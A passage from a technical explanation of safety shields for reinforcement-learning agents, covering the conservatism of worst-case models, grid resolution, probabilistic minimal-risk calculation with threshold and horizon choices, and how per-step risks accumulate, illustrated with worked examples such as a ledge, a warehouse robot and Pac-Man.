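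Their remedy is a second monitor, which compares each observation with the model's assumptions. When it detects a breach, the software pauses the agent, weakens the broken assumption and recomputes the shield. If no shield can meet the rules under the weaker assumption, the software also weakens a rule. For the mine, it changed the first rule so that high water requires pumping only when there is no methane. The agent with this adaptive shield met the repaired rules in every test, which is a weaker result than meeting the original rules, but those had become impossible to meet. Georgescu and colleagues also had to add the assumption that the methane repeatedly clears for two steps in a row, to ensure that the water would eventually go down.

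*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes another response, which Fulton and Platzer developed. The agent may choose only actions proven safe until the environment departs from the model. After that it may choose other actions, and learning can use a measure of distance from the modelled states to guide the agent back towards them. This makes unsafe behaviour less likely but no longer rules it out. Both methods also react only after the first departure from the model, which is too late if a surge overfills the tank in a single second.

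### When an opponent is the right model

The worst-case model fits best when the environment contains a real opponent. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone shares its airspace with a second drone, which is modelled as trying to cause a collision. The shield's guarantee holds however the second drone flies, as long as it makes only moves that the model includes. A probabilistic model would need an estimate of how often the second drone turns left or right, and a hostile pilot could make that estimate useless by changing tactics.

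Hsain and Almuhammadi also model network security this way, with a defender and an attacker taking turns on a small computer network. The analyst specifies what must never happen separately from what the attacker can do. They point out that a defence trained against one attacker may fail against another. In all five versions of the network they examined, the defender could keep to the safety rule against every permitted attack. But in simulated play against a learning attacker, the average share of machines kept clean was 22.7 per cent in one version and 80.7 per cent in another, even though the two versions' winning regions had nearly the same structure. The worst-case analysis establishes only that the rule can hold, so designers have to measure anything else they care about separately.

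A lack of data is another good reason to choose this model. An engineer can often read the limits of a valve or a motor from its data sheet, but measuring the distribution of its behaviour within those limits may take months, and that distribution can change as the part wears. Limits also remain valid through many changes that would invalidate a probability. If the household starts taking longer showers, the average outflow rises, but the tank's abstraction remains valid as long as the outflow stays below 1 litre a second.

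The model also suits harms for which the designers accept no risk, such as igniting the gas in a mine, because the exact probabilities then don't matter. But the designers must still be able to rule out some outcomes. If they can't rule out the valve jamming open at any moment, the opponent can jam it at the first step and flood the tank, so every state is a losing one.

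## Where over-approximation makes a monitor too strict

A monitor built on an over-approximation can block actions or policies that would have met the safety requirement, because the model may contain dangers that do not exist. This common problem is called conservatism. A model in which a valve may jam at any moment is an extreme case.

A worst-case monitor can be too strict for two main reasons. The model ignores how unlikely an outcome is, so the monitor guards against a rare slip as if it were certain. The model may also merge several real states into one, which then has moves that cannot happen in reality. Designers can reduce the strictness caused by rare outcomes by accepting some risk, but they need a more detailed model to address the strictness caused by merged states.

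### A ledge and a detour

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal that pays 20 points, and every step costs 1 point. Two walled paths lead there:

- The safe path takes 12 steps over firm ground.
- The short path takes 4 steps along a ledge. On step two, and again on step three, the robot slips off with a probability of 2 per cent, which ends the run.

The robot can turn back at any point without danger, and later rewards count in full.

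The safe path returns 20 − 12 = 8 points. On the short path, the robot gets across with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604 and scores 20 − 4 = 16. It falls on step two with probability 0.02, having paid 2 points, or on step three with probability 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, having paid 3. The expected return is therefore

0.9604 × 16 − 0.02 × 2 − 0.0196 × 3 ≈ 15.3,

and the total risk is 3.96 per cent. An agent that cares only about points will choose the ledge unless the designers charge it at least 184 points for a fall.

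A worst-case monitor treats whether the robot slips as the opponent's choice. The opponent would make the robot slip off at step two, so the monitor blocks that step, and the agent's best remaining policy is the safe path, with a return of 8.

Whether the monitor is too strict here depends on the requirement. If the robot must never fall, the monitor's strictness is justified, because the robot falls about once in 25 runs on the short path. If the designers accept a 5 per cent risk of falling, the short path meets the requirement, and the monitor needlessly reduces the agent's score by 7.3 points a run.

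### A merged cell closes both paths

Suppose the designers switch to a coarser map to save memory. One cell of the safe path lies right behind the wall of the ledge, and the new map puts it in the same square as the ledge cell where step two begins.

The model has to include everything that can happen from either real cell. "Forward" from the merged cell can therefore lead to the next cell of the safe path, to the next cell of the ledge, or over the edge. A wall keeps a robot on the safe path from falling, but the model no longer records which side of the wall the robot is on. The opponent picks the fall, so the monitor blocks "forward" from the merged cell.

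That blocks the safe path as well. The agent can wander near the start without ever breaking the rule, but it cannot reach the goal and loses a point for every step until the run ends. This strictness is a fault under any requirement, because the safe path carries no risk.

### Why probabilities alone change nothing

The monitor still blocks the ledge with the 2 per cent written into the model, as long as the threshold stays at zero.

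A violation of a safety property shows after finitely many steps. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it is positive if every step is possible. In a finite MDP, the risk of reaching a bad state under the agent's policy is therefore zero exactly when no possible path leads to one. A program can check this without knowing any probabilities, provided it knows which outcomes are possible.

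TempestPy, Pranger and Könighofer's software library, computes shields from both kinds of model, so designers can use it to confirm that the two kinds of monitor agree when the threshold is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that one of their probabilistic shields, which leaves every policy that meets the threshold unchanged, is identical to the classical shield when the threshold is zero.

The argument requires the MDP to be finite and the rule to be a safety property. With infinitely many actions, the agent might have policies with risks arbitrarily close to zero but none with zero risk. The minimal risk would then be zero in the limit, although every policy had some path to a violation. For goals such as "eventually reach the charger", which are not safety properties, probabilities can change the verdict even when the designers insist on certainty. Similarly, a coin tossed forever eventually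 lands heads with probability 1, even though an endless run of tails is a possible path.

For safety rules, the gain comes from accepting some risk:

| Monitor | Detailed map | Map with the merged cell |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, or probabilistic with threshold 0 | safe path only, return 8 | neither path |
| Probabilistic, threshold 0.01 | safe path only, return 8 | neither path |
| Probabilistic, threshold 0.05 | both paths, best return 15.3 | both paths, best return 15.3 |

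In the right-hand column, "forward" from the merged cell gets the higher of the two real risks, 2 per cent. With a threshold of 0.01, this imaginary risk is enough to close a path that is perfectly safe. With a threshold of 0.05, the error does not affect the agent, but if there were three merged cells in a row and the robot could not turn back, the imaginary risk would add up to 5.9 per cent and close the safe path again. Designers with little data face a similar problem because they have to allow for a slip probability above their best estimate.

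How designers express their tolerance for risk also matters. The shield of Jansen and colleagues allows an action if its risk, multiplied by a factor δ, is no greater than the risk of the safest action available. On the ledge, the safest action is to turn back, which has zero risk, so the slippery step fails the test for every δ above zero. The same happens to any risky action when a risk-free one is available. In the experiments of Heck and colleagues, every test model had a risk-free policy, and the shield allowed no risky choice for any δ they tried.

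### Detecting and measuring conservatism

The clearest symptom is a winning region that is empty or excludes the starting state, but the designers can't tell from this whether the task is impossible or the model is too coarse.

Software can also hide that a model is too strict. In states where no action meets the threshold, TempestPy's pre-shield allows the actions with the lowest risk. In a worst-case model without a horizon, every action in a losing state has a risk of 1, because the opponent can force a violation whatever the agent does. All actions then tie, so the shield allows all of them. A model that is far too strict can leave the agent with no protection, so the starting state is worth checking before training begins.

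A monitor can also be useless even when the winning region is large. On the coarse map of the ledge, the robot can always turn back, so every cell is in the winning region, but the robot cannot reach the goal.

Designers can run a more informative test by taking a policy they already know to be safe and logging every intervention. The 12-step walk along the safe path is such a policy. On the coarse map, the monitor stops it at the merged cell, so the designers also learn which cell to split. The test requires a policy that somebody has verified independently, such as a slow hand-written controller, and it reveals conservatism only along the routes that policy takes.

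The share of actions that the monitor allows is easier to compute but harder to interpret. The two paths have 14 cells between start and goal, each with a step forward and a step back, and the start has two exits, which makes 30 moves. The worst-case monitor allows 28 of them on the detailed map and 27 on the coarse map. The agent earns a return of 8 on the detailed map, but the one extra blocked move on the coarse map prevents it from ever reaching the goal. The share also depends on the agent. In a power-management model of Heck and colleagues, the same classical shield allowed 77 per cent of a greedy agent's actions and 98 per cent of a timid agent's. In a small corridor with slippery cells, it allowed as little as 2 per cent.

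Lost return measures what designers usually care about. Ideally, they would compare the best return under the monitor with the best return of any policy that meets the requirement, as in the comparison of 8 with 15.3. In practice they rarely know the second figure, so they have to compare several monitors. The wind experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps. With a threshold of 0, the drone learned to fly round a building and ended with a lower reward. With either of the other thresholds, it flew between the buildings, a little further from the walls than an agent without a shield.

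An agent without a shield is a poor baseline for measuring lost return, because it may earn reward by taking risks that the requirement forbids, or it may learn badly. In the wind experiment, the unshielded agent took the shortest path of all, but it learned more slowly and earned less than the two agents whose shields tolerated some risk.

### What a finer grid costs

Splitting the merged cell adds only one state and lets the monitor allow the safe path again. It doesn't change the result for the ledge, where the agent really can slip. Most systems are harder to fix this way. When heights and speeds vary continuously, every cell of a grid merges infinitely many states, and designers seldom know in advance which cells will make the monitor too strict.

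Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, measured the effect of over-approximation on systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. In their main example, a player must keep a ball bouncing with as few hits as possible. Every tenth of a second, the player decides whether to hit the ball, and a hit has an effect only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each bounce takes away a random 3 to 15 per cent of the ball's speed.

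The team divided all combinations of height and velocity into square cells. In their model, an action can lead from cell A to cell B if it can take at least one state in A to a state in B. They then solved the model as a game, which has both sources of conservatism. The opponent can choose the greatest loss of speed at every bounce, however improbable a long series of such bounces is. It can also choose a new state for the ball within its current cell at every move, so it can combine moves into a sequence that no real ball could follow.

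Computing the moves between cells exactly is impossible for many systems of this kind, so the team compared two approximations. The program JuliaReach calculates a region that is certain to contain every state the ball can reach but is usually somewhat too large. Sampling runs simulations from evenly spaced points in each cell and records where they end, so it can miss a move. To test the sampled shields, the team let an agent choose actions at random for a million episodes, because a trained agent might behave too well to expose a gap.

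| Cell width | Cells | Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 900,000 | JuliaReach | not given | no shield found |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | starting state classed as unsafe |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | shield, safe by construction |
| 0.02 | 900,000 | sampling, 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | shield, but the test found a violation |
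| 0.02 | 900,000 | sampling, 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | shield, no violation in the test |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | sampling, 4 points per dimension | 19 min | shield, no violation in the test |

Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 2 for each dimension. The ball has two dimensions, so the number of cells quadrupled, and a system with six dimensions would need 64 times as many. The second row shows that a coarse time step in JuliaReach's calculation can also make the monitor too strict. On the same grid, only a smaller time step brought the starting state into the winning region.

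Sampling was about 130 times as fast on the finer grid, but it did not guarantee safety. If sampling misses a possible move, the model can treat an unsafe action as safe, and this led to a violation on the coarser grid with only two sample points per dimension. For the shields that passed the test, the results gave 99 per cent confidence that at least 99.9999 per cent of episodes are safe. This is strong evidence, but only for a random agent in a simulator, whereas the JuliaReach shield's guarantee holds for every agent within the model.

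Coarse grids failed in the team's other examples too. For a car following another car, the starting state fell outside the winning region on a grid of 190,000 cells but inside it on one of 1.5 million. For an oil pump, the corresponding figures were 280,000 and 1.1 million. For a voltage converter, sampling the coarsest grid with two points per dimension produced a shield, but sampling with three or four points revealed more moves and classed the starting state as unsafe. The random agent found no violation under the two-point shield, but that shield is suspect because it exists only as a result of sparse sampling.

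### Choosing better cells

A grid works especially poorly when its lines cut across the system's motion. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a point that circles the origin and must stay out of a central disc. There are no actions to choose between, and the point never enters the disc unless it starts there. On a grid of 16 square cells, however, a cell beside the disc contains some state that moves into a cell overlapping the disc, so the whole cell counts as losing. Repeating this step marks neighbouring cells as losing too, until all 16 are.

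If the cells are instead ranges of angle and distance from the centre, the problem disappears. The distance never changes, so no safe cell leads to a losing one.

For the bouncing ball, the corresponding quantity is mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in free flight. A grid of energy and velocity needed 650 cells, compared with 520,000 for a grid of height and velocity, and the computing time fell from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. Pairing energy with height instead of velocity made every cell a losing one, because a rising ball and a falling ball with the same energy and height then share a cell.

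No such constant was available for a pole balancing on a cart. With a 20 × 20 grid of the pole's angle and angular velocity, every cell was losing, while a 30 × 30 grid produced a shield. The team ran the backward computation on the coarse grid for only three rounds, fitted a curve to the resulting boundary, and measured angular velocity relative to that curve. In the new coordinates, a grid with 400 cells, as many as the one that had failed, was enough to produce a shield.

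Better cells may also improve the return. In a satellite model, an agent that collects targets while avoiding obstacles scored 0.786 under the shield from the square grid and 1.499 under the shield from the polar grid. Brorholt and colleagues caution that neither shield was more permissive overall, so the gap may partly reflect how the learning went.

Merging cells after the game is solved does not make the shield stricter. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) presents a tool that joins neighbouring cells into larger rectangles if the shield allows the same actions in all of them. This reduces the shield's storage without changing its decisions, but the designers still have to solve the game on the fine grid first.

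Two modelling choices in the tool also affect strictness. Designers decide whether leaving the grid counts as safe or unsafe. If it counts as unsafe, the shield for the ball also forbids hitting a ball that is already very fast, since the hit could take it off the grid. Designers can also leave a variable out of the grid, in which case the tool gives it its starting value in every simulation. Unlike merging, which adds moves that are impossible in the real system, omitting a variable can remove real moves from the model, and the resulting shield may be unsafe. This choice therefore suits variables that do not affect safety, such as a count of the hits so far.

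## Building a probabilistic model and scoring each action

Designers who accept some risk need to know how risky each of the agent's possible actions is. In the ledge example, they could calculate this from a known slip probability. In most tasks, the probabilities are not known beforehand, and an action may lead to a violation only many steps later. Jansen and colleagues proposed a method for such tasks in 2018 and presented it again in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020). They estimate the probabilities by counting, put them into an MDP that contains only what matters for safety, and compute the minimal risk after each action. The shield then allows or blocks each action according to its risk.

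### Counting how the other agents move

The main test case is the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player's character collects dots in a maze while ghosts try to catch it. The model represents the maze as a graph, with positions as nodes and possible moves as edges. The character's moves always succeed, so all the uncertainty comes from the ghosts.

To learn how a ghost behaves, the team watches it in small mazes and counts its moves. Separate counts for every combination of ghost position and Pac-Man position would take a huge amount of data. The team therefore divides the maze into zones relative to the ghost, such as "near, to the north" or "far, to the east", and assumes that the ghost's behaviour depends only on the zone Pac-Man is in. If h(e, c) is the number of times the ghost took edge e while Pac-Man was in zone c, then

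probability of e = h(e, c) ÷ (the sum of h(e′, c) over all edges e′ that leave the ghost's position).

Suppose a ghost came to a junction 200 times with Pac-Man nearby to the north, and went north 150 times, east 30 times and west 20 times. The model gives these moves probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. Because the counts do not depend on exact positions, the designers can reuse them in larger mazes.

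Jansen and colleagues collect data until more of it would no longer change the model much, and they cite Hoeffding's inequality for an upper limit on the amount needed. By this inequality, ln(2/α) / (2d²) independent observations are enough to estimate a single probability to within d of its true value with confidence 1 − α. At 95 per cent confidence, 738 observations keep the error within 0.05, and about 18,400 keep it within 0.01. The designers need that many for each junction and zone, which is why they want few zones.

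Simple counting gives a probability of zero to any move that never occurred in the data, so the shield treats that move as impossible. Jansen and colleagues mention another way to turn counts into probabilities, the softmax function, which gives every listed move at least a small probability.

The zones can also lead the model to underestimate danger. For example, a ghost might move towards Pac-Man 90 per cent of the time from two cells away but only 50 per cent from five. If both distances count as "near" and are equally common in the data, the estimate for both is 70 per cent, which is too low at two cells. Merging cells in a worst-case model adds dangers and makes the monitor stricter, but averaging in a probabilistic model can err in either direction, so a monitor with a coarse probabilistic model may allow actions that it should block.

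### Leaving out the dots

The designers now combine the maze and the ghosts' probabilities into an MDP. Each state consists of the positions of Pac-Man and all the ghosts, and a marker for whose turn it is. On Pac-Man's turn the agent chooses an edge, and on a ghost's turn that ghost moves at random according to its estimated probabilities. A state is unsafe if a ghost has caught Pac-Man.

This model omits the dots, which determine the reward but don't affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. Leaving them out saves a lot of work because each dot can be either present or eaten, which doubles the number of states. For the classic maze, Jansen and colleagues give about 10⁵⁰ states for the full model and 10¹² for the safety-relevant one. About 126 dots are enough to account for the difference. If eating a certain dot made the ghosts harmless for a while, as in the original arcade game, that dot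 would have to stay in the model. When the rule involves deadlines or the order of events, the designers combine this smaller MDP with the rule's automaton, as they did for the charger rule.

### The minimal-risk recursion

The next task is to compute how likely a violation is within h steps. Let m(s, h) be the minimal risk from state s, and r(s, a, h) the minimal risk after taking action a there. Four equations define them:

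- m(s, h) = 1 if s is unsafe.
- m(s, 0) = 0 if s is safe.
- r(s, a, h) = the sum, over all next states s′, of P(s, a)(s′) × m(s′, h − 1).
- m(s, h) = the smallest r(s, a, h) over all actions a, if s is safe and h is at least 1.

The third equation has h − 1 on the right because the action itself uses one step. Like the calculation for the winning region, this one works backwards from the violations, but it averages over the possible outcomes instead of assuming the worst one. If the model contains a real opponent, as Pranger and Könighofer's software allows, the recursion takes the largest value on the opponent's turns.

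In a three-state example small enough to work out by hand, a warehouse robot is on the open floor, in a narrow aisle that forklifts use, or in a collision.

| Position and action | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Open floor, stay | open floor with probability 0.98, collision 0.02 |
| Open floor, enter aisle | aisle with probability 1 |
| Aisle, back out | open floor with probability 0.9, collision 0.1 |
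| Aisle, wait | aisle with probability 0.8, collision 0.2 |

With one step left, only an immediate collision counts. On the open floor, entering the aisle has a risk of 0 and staying has a risk of 0.02, so the minimal risk is 0. In the aisle, backing out has the minimal risk, 0.1.

With two steps left, the calculation uses these results. Entering the aisle has a risk of 0.1, the minimal risk there with one step left. Staying has a risk of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. In the aisle, backing out has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and waiting has a risk of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

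The third round works the same way. For example, staying on the open floor has a risk of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396.

| Steps h | Open floor: stay | Open floor: enter aisle | Aisle: back out | Aisle: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.0396 | 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.28 |

Entering the aisle is clearly the more dangerous choice over two or three steps, even though it looks like the safest action on the open floor over a single step.

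According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the computing time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. If an exact calculation requires too much computation, the shield needs upper bounds on the risk, since an underestimate could let a dangerous action through. This matters most when there is no horizon. The recursion then has no last round and its values rise toward the true risk, so a program that stops early underestimates it. Pranger and Könighofer's library uses algorithms that avoid this error.

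Every figure in the table is the risk if the robot acts as safely as possible after the action being scored. The agent may not do so, because it is pursuing reward. Jansen and colleagues also consider the risk if all later choices are as dangerous as possible. Staying on the open floor would then have a three-step risk of 0.216 instead of 0.0396, and the other three actions would have even higher risks. A threshold of 0.05 would block every action in both positions. Shields therefore normally use the minimal risk, although this gives a weaker guarantee, which the next section examines.

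### Two rules for allowing an action

The simplest rule uses an absolute threshold ε and allows action a in state s if r(s, a, h) ≤ ε.

The relative rule of Jansen and colleagues compares each action with the safest one available. In the notation above, it allows an action if

δ × r(s, a, h) ≤ m(s, h).

At δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield allows everything. At δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the best one. A higher δ thus makes the shield stricter, whereas a higher ε makes it more lenient. For the robot, with a horizon of three steps, the rules give these verdicts:

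| Action | Risk | ε = 0.05 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, stay | 0.0396 | allow | allow | allow |
| Open floor, enter aisle | 0.1 | block | block | allow |
| Aisle, back out | 0.118 | block | allow | allow |
| Aisle, wait | 0.28 | block | block | allow |

The relative rule always leaves the agent at least one action, because the safest action passes the test for every δ. The absolute rule can block every action, as it does with both actions in the aisle. Jansen and colleagues favored the relative rule mainly for this reason, pointing out that in some states every action carries a large risk.

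But the relative rule is stricter when the available actions carry little risk than when they carry a lot. If two actions have risks of 0.0001 and 0.001, the rule with δ = 0.5 blocks the second, although it would cause an accident only once in a thousand attempts. If the risks are 0.4 and 0.7, the same rule allows both actions, including the one that will probably end in an accident.

The relative rule is strictest when a zero-risk action exists, because it then blocks every action that carries any risk, as it did on the ledge. A short horizon can make this dangerous. With h = 1, the robot's only zero-risk action on the open floor is to enter the aisle, so the rule blocks staying, however small δ is, and forces the robot into the more dangerous place.

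Both rules need only the table of risks, so designers can change ε or δ without recomputing it. Jansen and colleagues use this for what they call iterative weakening. When the agent stops making progress, the shield lowers δ slightly to allow more actions, then restores the old value once the agent advances again.

### When no action qualifies

A shield with an absolute threshold needs a fallback for states such as the aisle, where no action meets the threshold. An agent can reach such a state even if every earlier action met the threshold, because an unlikely outcome occurred or the danger lay beyond the horizon. With h = 1 and ε = 0.05, the shield lets the robot enter the aisle at a computed risk of 0, and on the next step neither action meets the threshold.

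Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield falls back on the actions with the lowest risk, which for the robot in the aisle means backing out. Designers can instead specify a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing. A fixed action is easy to understand and test, but it isn't always the safest, and in the aisle stopping would be worse than backing out.

A third fallback gives the agent a little more freedom. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) first applies an absolute threshold, normally 0.05. If no action passes, it allows every action whose risk is within κ of the lowest available risk, where κ is normally 0.01. In the aisle, the limit is 0.118 + 0.01 = 0.128, so the robot still has to back out. If a second exit had a risk of 0.12, the agent could choose either exit. Because κ limits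 a difference and not a ratio, this test would not restrict the agent to zero-risk actions when one exists.

### How far ahead to calculate

As the drone's collision risk showed, a small risk at every step accumulates. An unavoidable risk of 0.001 per step becomes a 63 per cent risk over 1,000 steps and approaches 100 per cent as the run gets longer.

Without a horizon, the minimal risk after every action is therefore 1, so an absolute threshold below 1 blocks every action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the unbounded version as almost as conservative as a shield that accepts no risk. The relative rule fails in the opposite way by allowing every action, because they all have the same minimal risk.

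An unbounded horizon works if the agent can escape the danger for good. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's test environments, an agent has to reach a goal without slipping into lava and is at risk only on certain slippery tiles. Its total risk stays small, so they could set thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 with no limit on the number of steps.

Long horizons also magnify errors in the estimated probabilities, which is another reason Jansen and colleagues give for keeping horizons short. If the true risk per step is 0.0012 but the model uses 0.001, the error in the total risk is 0.2 percentage points over 10 steps and almost 7 points over 1,000.

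A shield with a short horizon cannot detect dangers that arise later. For example, Pac-Man may enter a part of the maze where three ghosts will surround it 15 steps later. In experiments with a 10-step horizon, the shield could not reliably keep Pac-Man from being surrounded when there were three or four ghosts.

Brorholt and colleagues varied the horizon from 6 to 200 steps, using a threshold of 0.05 and probabilities that their software learned during training. In the "crossroads" environment, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a better-paid road with a risk of slipping, and then follows it for 100 steps. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. In "aircraft", it has to keep its height away from that of another plane. These are averages over 100 repetitions:

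| Horizon | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward | Aircraft: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 | 8.2% |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 | 8.3% |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 | 8.3% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 | 8.3% |

At the crossroads, a horizon of 75 steps was no better than one of 6. The only decision that matters comes at the start, and a shield that misses the danger there can't correct the mistake later. Near the gravity well, each extension of the horizon made the agent safer but reduced its reward. For the aircraft, nothing changed beyond 25 steps, so a longer horizon would only waste computing time. Designers can look for such a plateau by raising the horizon until the shield's decisions stop changing.

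A designer has to choose the threshold ε and the horizon h together. With ε = 0.05, the warehouse robot may enter the aisle if h = 1, but has to stay on the open floor if h is 2 or 3. At h = 4, the risk of staying rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0396 = 0.0588, and no action available from the open floor meets the threshold. A longer horizon in this warehouse therefore requires a higher threshold.

### Splitting the calculation into small pieces

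Even the safety-relevant model of Pac-Man is too large to handle in one piece. At one byte per state, a table of 10¹² states would fill a terabyte. Pranger and Könighofer's software lists every state individually, which they say limits it to small state spaces.

Jansen and colleagues instead compute the risks separately for each state in which Pac-Man has to choose an action. From that state, the program builds only the part of the MDP that the agents can reach within the horizon. This part has about a million states. The program can also ignore any ghost too far away to reach Pac-Man within the horizon. If both move one cell per step and the horizon is 10 steps, it can ignore every ghost more than 20 cells away.

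This separation does not distort the results, because the relative rule never blocks the safest action and the minimal risk from any state is therefore the same with or without the shield. The program can score each state without knowing what the shield will block in the others, and it can spread the work over several processors.

Designers may also shield only the states where accidents are likely. In a warehouse example, all the forklifts had to deliver to the same exit, so the shield covered between two and eight crossings near it. Shielding further crossings made little difference.

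### Treating the ghosts one at a time

Much of the model's size comes from the number of agents. In a maze with 200 positions, Pac-Man and four ghosts can be arranged in 200⁵, or 3.2 × 10¹¹, ways. Pac-Man and one ghost have only 40,000 arrangements. Jansen and colleagues therefore compute the risk from each ghost separately and combine the results. If two ghosts independently catch Pac-Man with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, the combined risk is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.28.

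The calculation is exact if Pac-Man follows a fixed route and the ghosts move independently. It can give the wrong risk if the ghosts coordinate, for example by blocking opposite exits.

Even with independent ghosts, combining the separate minimal risks can understate the danger, because each calculation finds the best escape from only one ghost. Suppose ghosts approach Pac-Man from both ends of a corridor. It can escape the left-hand ghost by running right and the right-hand ghost by running left, so both separate risks are 0 and so is the combined figure, yet Pac-Man has nowhere to go. The gap between the combined figure and the actual risk is widest when the agent is surrounded.

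A more cautious calculation fixes a single escape route and adds up the risk from each ghost along it. The sum is never lower than the true minimal risk, whether or not the ghosts are independent. It may be much higher if the route is poor, so designers would want to try several routes and keep the lowest sum.

With these simplifications, the team computed shields for four mazes on a single processor core:

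| Maze | Ghosts | Separate calculations | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 1 hour 1 minute |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 5 hours 32 minutes |

Calculations took 0.07 to 0.18 seconds on average and were no slower in the largest maze than in the smallest. Total time grew mainly because there were more states to score.

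### Computing the risks between decisions

Most of those states never come up in a particular game. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids scoring them by computing the risks while the agent is running. This is possible when the agent has some time between decisions. For instance, a robot that has entered a corridor doesn't have to choose again until it reaches the other end.

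The team demonstrated the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake has to eat five apples of its own colour and avoid collisions. When the learning agent's snake enters a corridor, the program starts work on the next crossing:

1. It lists the positions that the other snake could reach by the time the agent arrives, with their probabilities.
2. From each of these positions, it builds a small MDP that covers the next h steps.
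3. For each exit from the crossing, it computes the minimal risk, averaged over the other snake's possible positions.
4. It applies the relative rule and blocks the exits that are too dangerous.

If the other snake makes a choice in the meantime, the program can update the result. Suppose the left exit has a risk of 0.3 if the other snake turns towards it and 0 if it turns away, and both turns are equally likely. The initial risk is 0.15. Once the other snake has turned away, the risk falls to 0 and the left exit becomes available. If an exit's initial risk is 0, it stays 0 whatever the other snake does, so the program doesn't need to score that exit again.

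Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 of these calculations on an ordinary laptop processor. With horizons of up to 17 steps, each took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three. Close to 30 steps, the average exceeded 10 seconds. The time grows exponentially here because each additional crossing multiplies the number of positions the snakes can reach. The recursion's running time is proportional to the horizon only when the set of states stays the same. The length of the snakes had little effect. In training with a horizon of 15, the shielded snake never lost through a collision.

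The team contrasts these times with the largest Pac-Man shield, which took about six hours to compute with a horizon of 10. The comparison is rough because the games differ and the Pac-Man shield was complete before play began. Online shielding spreads the computation over the run, and if an agent keeps returning to the same crossing, the program may repeat the same calculation many times unless it stores the results.

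The method also depends on the calculation finishing before the agent has to act. A factory robot whose tasks last several minutes can use a horizon of 30 steps, and it can wait at a junction if the result is late. A drone in gusty wind has to act at every step, so it needs a table of risks computed before take-off.

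## What probability guarantee the monitored agent has

A shield with a threshold of 0.1 does not necessarily keep the agent's risk at or below 10 per cent. The shield evaluates each action by its minimal risk, which assumes that the agent acts safely afterwards. An agent that pursues reward may take another risk at the next step, and the shield may allow that one too.

### How permitted risks add up

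In the earlier task with a harmless action A and a risky action B, each use of B causes an accident with probability 0.1. If a shield allows B at every step, the risk of an accident over four steps can reach 34 per cent, although the designers accept only 10 per cent.

The threshold places only a weak limit on the total risk. If every state the agent visits offers an action that meets the threshold ε, each step has at most an ε probability of causing an accident. The risk over n steps is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, and an agent that always takes B reaches this limit. With ε = 0.05 and 100 steps, the limit is 99.4 per cent. Designers could choose ε to make the limit acceptable. To limit the risk over four steps to 10 per cent, they would need ε = 0.026, but the shield would then never allow B, even though using it once is within the accepted risk.

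Forbidding B altogether, or allowing it only once, would close this gap. Permissive policies take the second approach. A permissive policy gives the agent sets of allowed actions instead of single actions. The sets are chosen so that every agent that keeps to them meets the requirement. Könighofer and colleagues object that such policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

They therefore prefer to keep allowing B at every step. This follows the principle of the classical shield, which allows an action as long as the agent can still meet the requirement afterwards.

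Whether a limit on the risk of each decision is enough depends on who relies on it. Once a drone has survived a risky action, that earlier risk can do no more harm, and it seems reasonable for its operator to judge the next action afresh. But someone responsible for 1,000 such drones would see about 344 accidents, rather than the 100 that a risk of 10 per cent suggests. A guarantee for a whole mission or a fleet therefore needs a bound calculated from the start of the run.

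### Why no shield can have both guarantees

Heck and colleagues use a bound of this kind. With a threshold of zero, the classical shield has strong safety (every shielded policy is safe) and strong permissiveness (the shield leaves every safe policy unchanged). They prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield has both properties.

The proof uses a simple example in which a coin toss sends the agent to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. Each room has a safe door and a fatal door, and the threshold is 0.5.

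| Policy | Choice in room 1 | Choice in room 2 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal door in room 1 only | fatal | safe | 0.5 |
| Fatal door in room 2 only | safe | fatal | 0.5 |
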